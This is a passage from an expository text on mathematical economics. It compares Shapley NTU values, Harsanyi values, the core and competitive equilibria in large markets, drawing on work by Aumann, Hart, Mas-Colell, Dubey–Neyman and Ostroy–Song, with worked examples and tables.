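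With infinitely many kinds of trader, it is not enough for each trader's utility to be smooth, so Aumann's 1975 paper assumes uniform smoothness. In Dubey and Neyman's proof, uniformity keeps all the weights λₜ between two positive numbers. λₜ times a trader's marginal utility of a good must equal the good's price, so two traders' weights are in inverse proportion to their marginal utilities. If some traders had marginal utilities close to zero, their weights could be arbitrarily large compared with everyone else's. Dubey and Neyman exclude this by requiring that marginal utilities have a common positive lower bound on any bounded set of bundles, that utilities have a common upper bound, and that every endowment gives its owner at least some fixed positive utility.

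Theorists have used opposite assumptions about what happens when a trader has none of a good. Hart's simplified version bounds marginal utilities away from both zero and infinity. Dubey and Neyman instead require the marginal utility of a good to be infinite when a trader has none of it, which ensures that in an efficient allocation almost every trader consumes either all goods or none. They note that this condition leaves their class of markets with no member in common with Aumann's. The same theorem holds in both classes, which suggests that behaviour near zero is a technical matter rather than the source of the result.

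The market with two types of trader satisfies neither set of assumptions. The marginal utility of good b is infinite for someone who has good a and no b, which violates Hart's bounds. Utilities are also unbounded, and a trader's own endowment gives a utility of 0, which violates Dubey and Neyman's conditions. The theorem therefore does not apply to this example, but its conclusion still holds, since one can calculate the values of the finite markets directly and show that they approach the competitive allocation.

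### What remains true when utilities have kinks

If utilities are not smooth, several lists of prices may fit the same allocation, but value allocations are still competitive. As in the glove market, the value averages what newcomers add to slightly unbalanced groups. Each contribution is close to λₜuₜ(xₜ) + p·(eₜ − xₜ) for one of the price lists that fit the whole market, so the average has the same form with an average price list in place of p. This average list also fits the allocation, because any mixture of fitting lists does. If each trader gets the value without transfers, each trader's budget must balance at the average prices, so the allocation is competitive at those prices.

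Hart sketches the proof differently. The value of the weighted game is in the core of that game, so it is in the inner core of the original market and therefore in the ordinary core. In a large market, the ordinary core contains only competitive allocations. The theorems that Paul Champsaur proved for growing markets and Hart proved for a continuum hold with or without money.

The converse can fail, as a small change to the example shows. Let type-1 traders have the utility min(a, b) and type-2 traders √min(a, b), so that both need the goods in equal amounts. A coalition can then put together min(x, y) complete pairs, and with q = m²/4 as before its worth is

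v_λ(x, y) = min(x, y) + qy.

This function has a ridge at x = y. As in the balanced glove market, the first term gives each type 1/2. The second term adds q for type 2, so the value of the weighted game is 1/2 for type 1 and 1/2 + q for type 2. Without transfers, type 1 gets 1 − q, which must equal its value of 1/2, so q = 1/2. The only value allocation with positive weights again gives everyone half a unit of each good.

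But many other allocations are competitive. If a unit of good a costs 0.9 and a unit of b costs 0.1, a type-1 trader sells a tenth of a unit of a and buys nine tenths of a unit of b. A type-2 trader ends up with a tenth of a unit of each good. All markets clear, as they do at any other positive prices that add up to 1. The weights that make this allocation efficient have q = 0.1, and the value of the weighted game then gives type 1 0.5 rather than 0.9. The square root in type 2's utility makes the frontier bend smoothly but does not remove the kink, which comes from the way people combine the goods.

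Hart's *Measure-Based Values of Market Games* summarizes both directions in a "value principle". Under perfect competition, all value allocations are competitive, but the converse also requires enough differentiability. With kinks, the set of value allocations can also be empty. If a market without money has the same structure as the lamp market, its weighted games may have no asymptotic value, which would leave no value allocations to compare with the competitive ones.

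### Weights at which the transfers vanish

Ostroy and Song describe the same condition as a problem of finding suitable weights. For any weights that add up to 1, they find the outcome with the largest weighted sum of utilities and the payoffs that correspond to a supporting slope. Person i's money transfer, mᵢ, is the weighted utility i gets directly from the outcome minus the payoff i is due, so i has to pay when mᵢ is positive. In an exchange economy with smooth utilities, the transfer is p·(xₜ − eₜ), the amount by which trader t has overspent.

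They then adjust the weights and look for a fixed point, much as in Shapley's existence argument. The new weight of person i is

(γᵢ + mᵢ⁺) / (1 + Σ mⱼ⁺),

where γᵢ is the old weight and mᵢ⁺ equals mᵢ if i has to pay and 0 otherwise. Ostroy and Song state that all transfers are zero at a fixed point. With this formula that is not quite right, because it raises the weights of the people who already get too much. In the market with two types, the weights (1, 0) give all the goods to type 1, who would then owe 1/2. The formula gives type 1 a new weight of (1 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 1, so these weights are a fixed point in spite of the debt. The weights (0, 1) are another, with type 2 owing 1/4.

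The remedy is to raise the weights of those who should receive money. This changes the weights (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3), and neither extreme is a fixed point any longer. Transfers must be zero at any fixed point of the corrected rule. Otherwise, only people due to receive money could have positive weights, and the payers would have zero weight and so no weighted utility to pay with. In the example, transfers are zero at weights of about (0.414, 0.586), which are in the ratio 1 to √2.

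Zero transfers alone don't make the marginal products add up to the worth, so Ostroy and Song also require the outcome and the payoffs to be unique at the fixed point. This uniqueness corresponds to a gradient rather than a range of slopes. At the weights 1 and √2, the Euler gap (the excess of the marginal products over the worth) is 0.172 per copy of the market when there are two traders of each type, and 0.0025 when there are a hundred. These figures are the same as for the market with money and worth √(xy), because the additional term m²y/4 is linear in y and adds as much to the marginal products as to the worth.

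The gap matters for whether a single trader can influence the market. In Hart's *Values of Perfectly Competitive Economies* (2001), agents cannot affect prices on their own because each of them is negligible. Ostroy and Song argue that a continuum of agents does not guarantee this, with or without transferable utility, but that differentiable preferences do.

Suppose an auctioneer asks a million traders of each type for their preferences and then carries out a competitive allocation for the reported economy. With the smooth utilities, honest traders spend half their income on each good. A type-1 trader who lies can at most appear to spend everything on one good or the other. This changes the relative price of a and b by about one part in a million, which is too little to make up for the distorted bundle the trader would receive.

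With the utilities min(a, b) and √min(a, b), suppose the auctioneer chooses equal prices whenever they clear the markets. An honest type-1 trader then gets a utility of 1/2. Now suppose one type-1 trader claims to need 1 percent more of good a than of good b, and to get a little use out of any further units of a. If both prices are positive, the reported demand for a slightly exceeds the supply. If a is free, the liar asks for unlimited amounts of it. The markets can therefore clear only if b is free and a is not. This changes the outcome for all two million traders. Type-2 traders get nothing useful, honest type-1 traders get a utility of 1, and the liar gets about 0.99.

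## A large market where the Harsanyi value leaves the core

In a large market without money, smooth utilities make the Shapley NTU value agree with competitive equilibrium, and so with the core, but they don't guarantee this for the Harsanyi value. In *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) constructed a smooth economy with many agents and only one competitive equilibrium. Harsanyi value allocations exist in this economy, but the equilibrium is not one of them. The example is robust, meaning that small changes to the economy don't restore the agreement.

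### The potential of a large market

The Harsanyi value gives each player a weighted utility equal to their marginal contribution to the potential. In a large market, this contribution is a partial derivative of the potential. *Egalitarian Solutions of Large Games*, a pair of papers by Hart and Mas-Colell, develops the theory for large games without transferable utility.

Fix the utility weights, and let V(z) be the set of weighted payoffs, one for each type of trader, that a coalition with profile z can give its members. The potential P is zero for the empty coalition and must satisfy

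∇P(z) lies on the frontier of V(z), for every profile z.

The payoffs ∇P at the profile of the whole market are called egalitarian. They are a Harsanyi value if they also give the largest weighted sum of utilities that the whole market can reach.

With transferable utility, this is the linear equation z·∇P(z) = v(z). If the game is homogeneous, P = v solves it by Euler's theorem. The equation is usually nonlinear without transferable utility, because the frontier is usually curved.

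Take the earlier market without money again, where type 1 owns good a and type 2 owns good b, but let everyone get utility √w from w complete pairs of the goods. A coalition with x traders of type 1 and y of type 2 can put together min(x, y) pairs, and giving someone a utility of u takes u² pairs. With equal weights, the potential must therefore satisfy

x(∂P/∂x)² + y(∂P/∂y)² = min(x, y).

The function P = min(x, y) solves this equation wherever x and y differ. If x is smaller, the gradient is (1, 0) and both sides equal x. P has a kink on the line x = y, so it has no gradient there.

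Hart points out that the equation may have no smooth solution even when V is extremely well behaved, so the kink in the potential need not come from the kink in the utility function. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore accept potentials with kinks if their slopes are bounded and they satisfy the equation at almost every profile. These conditions admit too many functions, just as any zigzag line with slopes of 1 and −1 satisfies the equation (f′)² = 1 everywhere except at the corners.

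### The cheapest order of arrival

To choose among the solutions, imagine that the traders arrive gradually. At time t the coalition has profile z(t), which grows from nobody at t = 0 to the whole market, with profile Z, at t = 1. The mix of newcomers, given by the derivative ż(t), can change along the way. Define

c(z, p) = the largest value of p·a over all payoffs a in V(z).

This is the most that newcomers in the proportions p could receive in total if the coalition with profile z chose the payoffs that suited them best. The potential is the smallest total that any order of arrival can produce:

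P(Z) = inf ∫₀¹ c(z(t), ż(t)) dt, over all paths z from 0 to Z.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a smooth potential P exists. Along any path, it rises at the rate ∇P(z)·ż. Since ∇P(z) is one of the payoff vectors in V(z), this rate is at most c(z, ż), so the integral of c along the path is at least P(Z). The two are equal if, at every moment, ∇P(z) is the best payoff vector in V(z) for the people then arriving. Hart states that the formula always gives a generalised solution, that no other solution starting from zero is larger, and that it gives the smooth solution whenever there is one.

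With transferable utility, only one path has a finite cost. If the newcomers' mix of types differed from the coalition's, the coalition could raise the newcomers' total payoff without limit by moving payoff from one type to the other. The newcomers must therefore always have the same mix as the coalition, which makes the path a straight line. This is why *Egalitarian Solutions of Large Games* describes the formula as a generalisation of Aumann and Shapley's diagonal principle.

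Without transfers, a coalition can do only so much for a particular group of newcomers. Other orders of arrival then have finite costs too, and some may be cheaper than the straight line. In the market with complete pairs, three ways of reaching the profile (1, 1) cost:

| Order of arrival | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both types together, in equal numbers | 1.414 |
| All of type 1, then all of type 2 | 1 |
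| All of type 2, then all of type 1 | 1 |

On the straight path, equal numbers of both types share the pairs, so the two types together get a total utility of 2 × √(1/2) ≈ 1.414. If all of type 1 arrives first, that stage adds nothing to the total, because good a is useless alone. When type 2 follows, the coalition can give each type-2 trader at most one pair, for a utility of 1. The same holds in the opposite order. No path gives a total below 1, because the coalition's min(x, y) never rises faster than the total.

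The tie between the last two orders produces the kink. Similarly, if two roads lead around a lake, the shortest travel time has a kink where both take equally long, because a different road is faster on each side of that point. With a small surplus of type 2, bringing type 2 in first gives the minimum, and the gradient is (1, 0). With a small surplus of type 1, the gradient is (0, 1).

By Hart's theorem, the potential fails to be differentiable at a profile if and only if more than one path has the lowest cost. Where the potential has a gradient, the gradient determines the mix of the last arrivals, and one can trace the path back from there.

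The finite games behind the continuum confirm that this potential is the relevant one. Give the complete-pairs market k traders of each type and compute the finite potential step by step:

| Traders of each type | Potential divided by k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.911 |
| limit | 1 |

The numbers approach 1, the minimum cost over all paths, rather than 1.414, the cost of the straight line. The second part of *Egalitarian Solutions of Large Games* proves such convergence for potentials and payoffs, and calls it the "definitive justification" for the definitions in the continuum.

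At a kink, convergence allows a range of payoffs. In the balanced market, the gradients on the two sides are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (1/2, 1/2), lies inside the frontier because the frontier bends outward. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore count as egalitarian every payoff vector on the frontier that gives each type at least as much as some average of the nearby gradients. Every efficient division of this market qualifies. Among these, (0.707, 0.707) has the largest sum of utilities, so the Harsanyi value gives each type half of the goods.

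### Why a smooth potential leads to the core

Hart calls a Harsanyi value tight if its potential is differentiable at the market's profile. Every tight Harsanyi value of a market game is in the core.

The proof compares the potential P with the weighted game v_λ. The straight path to any profile yields exactly that coalition's weighted worth, so P is never larger than v_λ. The two are equal at the market's own profile, because the Harsanyi value attains the largest weighted sum there and, since P is homogeneous, the same payoffs add up to P by Euler's theorem.

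The graph of P therefore touches the graph of v_λ from below. Since P is smooth at that point and v_λ is concave, the two graphs have the same tangent plane there, and this plane lies on or above the graph of v_λ everywhere. So no coalition could improve on the payoffs, even if its members could transfer weighted utility. The payoffs are also the gradient of v_λ, so a tight Harsanyi value is also a Shapley NTU value.

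The argument requires the straight path to have the lowest cost. Haruo Imai had already studied the Harsanyi value of large homogeneous games with finitely many types in *On Harsanyi's solution* (1983), and approached the equivalence with competitive allocations this way. According to Hart, however, Imai assumed the diagonal principle rather than proving it, and the problem looked quite difficult without that assumption. The market with complete pairs shows how much the argument depends on the assumption, because the straight path there has a cost 41 percent above the minimum.

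Hart reports that a differentiable potential exists for hyperplane games "with great generality". Every frontier in these games is flat, so at each profile only one mix of newcomers has a finite cost and there is no choice of path. Hart concludes that kinks are essentially a consequence of non-transferable utility.

### A smooth market with one core point

In the complete-pairs market, the Harsanyi value stays in the core. Any positive prices clear that market, so every division is competitive, including the equal one. We can move the value out of the core by making the utility function smooth in a way that favours one type. The following market shows how this can happen, though it is much simpler than a general economy and is not Hart and Mas-Colell's own example.

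Keep the same traders and endowments, and let everyone's utility be √w, with

w = (0.9·a⁻⁵⁰ + 0.1·b⁻⁵⁰)^(−1/50).

This function is smooth and concave for positive amounts of both goods. The size w of a bundle is at least min(a, b) and at most 4.8 percent above it. But when someone has equal amounts of the two goods, a small increase in good a adds nine times as much to w as the same increase in good b.

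Since everyone has the same tastes and the two goods are in equal supply, the markets clear only if people want equal amounts of both. This requires a price of 0.9 for good a and 0.1 for good b. Type-1 traders can then buy 0.9 units of each good, and type-2 traders 0.1 units. In the continuum, this competitive allocation is the only point in the core.

It is also the Shapley NTU value. Write F(x, y) for the total size that a coalition's goods provide, which is the formula for w with x and y in place of a and b. If type 1 has weight 3 and type 2 has weight 1, the weighted worth is

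v_λ(x, y) = √( F(x, y)·(9x + y) ).

This function is smooth, and its gradient at (1, 1) is (2.846, 0.316). The competitive allocation gives type 1 a weighted utility of 3√0.9 ≈ 2.846 and type 2 a utility of √0.1 ≈ 0.316. These match the gradient, so no transfers are needed.

The competitive allocation is not a Harsanyi value at the same weights. The straight path to (1, 1) has cost 2.846 + 0.316 = 3.162, but if all of type 1 arrives before type 2, the cost is less than 1.024. On the lowest-cost path the last arrivals are all of type 2, so the egalitarian payoffs at these weights give almost everything to that type, while the competitive allocation gives it only a tenth of the goods.

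Other weights do produce a Harsanyi value. Lowering the weight of type 1 favors the order in which type 1 arrives last. The two orders of arrival tie at weights that are within 2.4 percent of each other. The potential then has a kink at the market's profile, and the division with the largest weighted sum counts as egalitarian, as it did with complete pairs. This division gives each type close to half of the goods.

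| Solution | Type 1's fraction of the goods, one trader of each type | Type 1's fraction, large market |
|---|---|---|
| Core | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Shapley NTU value | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Harsanyi value | 0.5 | between 0.48 and 0.52 |

With one trader of each type, both values are the Nash solution. As the market grows, the Shapley NTU value moves to the competitive allocation, but the Harsanyi value stays near the equal split. Changing 0.9 to 0.89 or 50 to 51 hardly affects this. (The square root is infinitely steep at zero, which Hart's conditions for market games exclude, but in this market one can bound the costs of the paths directly.)

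The Shapley NTU value therefore requires only that v_λ be smooth, which it is when the utilities are smooth. The Harsanyi value requires a smooth potential, and the potential can have a kink at a profile where every utility function and v_λ are smooth.

### A defect, or a sign that small coalitions matter?

Someone who wants a value to predict market outcomes could call this a defect. The Harsanyi value near an equal split depends on coalitions that contain everyone of one type and hardly anyone of the other. Such coalitions produce very little and almost never arise by chance in a large market. The value also hardly reflects that good a is worth nine times as much as good b at the margin. This reading is consistent with Hart's earlier conjecture that the Shapley NTU value may be better suited to large games.

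However, the Harsanyi value depends on unbalanced coalitions by design. It builds each coalition's division on those of smaller coalitions, no matter how many traders there are. The Shapley NTU value avoids the problem only through the step that Roth criticized with his game. Anyone convinced by his objection has little reason to prefer the Shapley NTU value here merely because its answer is competitive.

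The Harsanyi value can also be far from the core in payoffs and yet leave coalitions little to gain by breaking away. In the smooth market, the equal split gives type 1 far less than the 90 percent it gets in the core. If all type-1 traders break away with 96 percent of the type-2 traders, they no longer have to provide bundles for the traders they leave behind, and they lose little by having slightly less of good b. Each of them can then have a bundle about 1 percent larger. No coalition can do much better, because w is so close to min(a, b). Even a small cost of organising a coalition would therefore be enough to deter traders from leaving the equal split, although it lies outside the exact core.

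The non-equivalence seems to weaken the general claim that values become competitive in large markets more than it weakens the Harsanyi value as a standard of fair division. *Consistent Values And The Core In Continuum Market Games With Two Types* (Leviatan, 1998) also weakens that claim by showing that the consistent value need not belong to the core, even with only two types of trader, though it gives conditions under which the two solutions agree.
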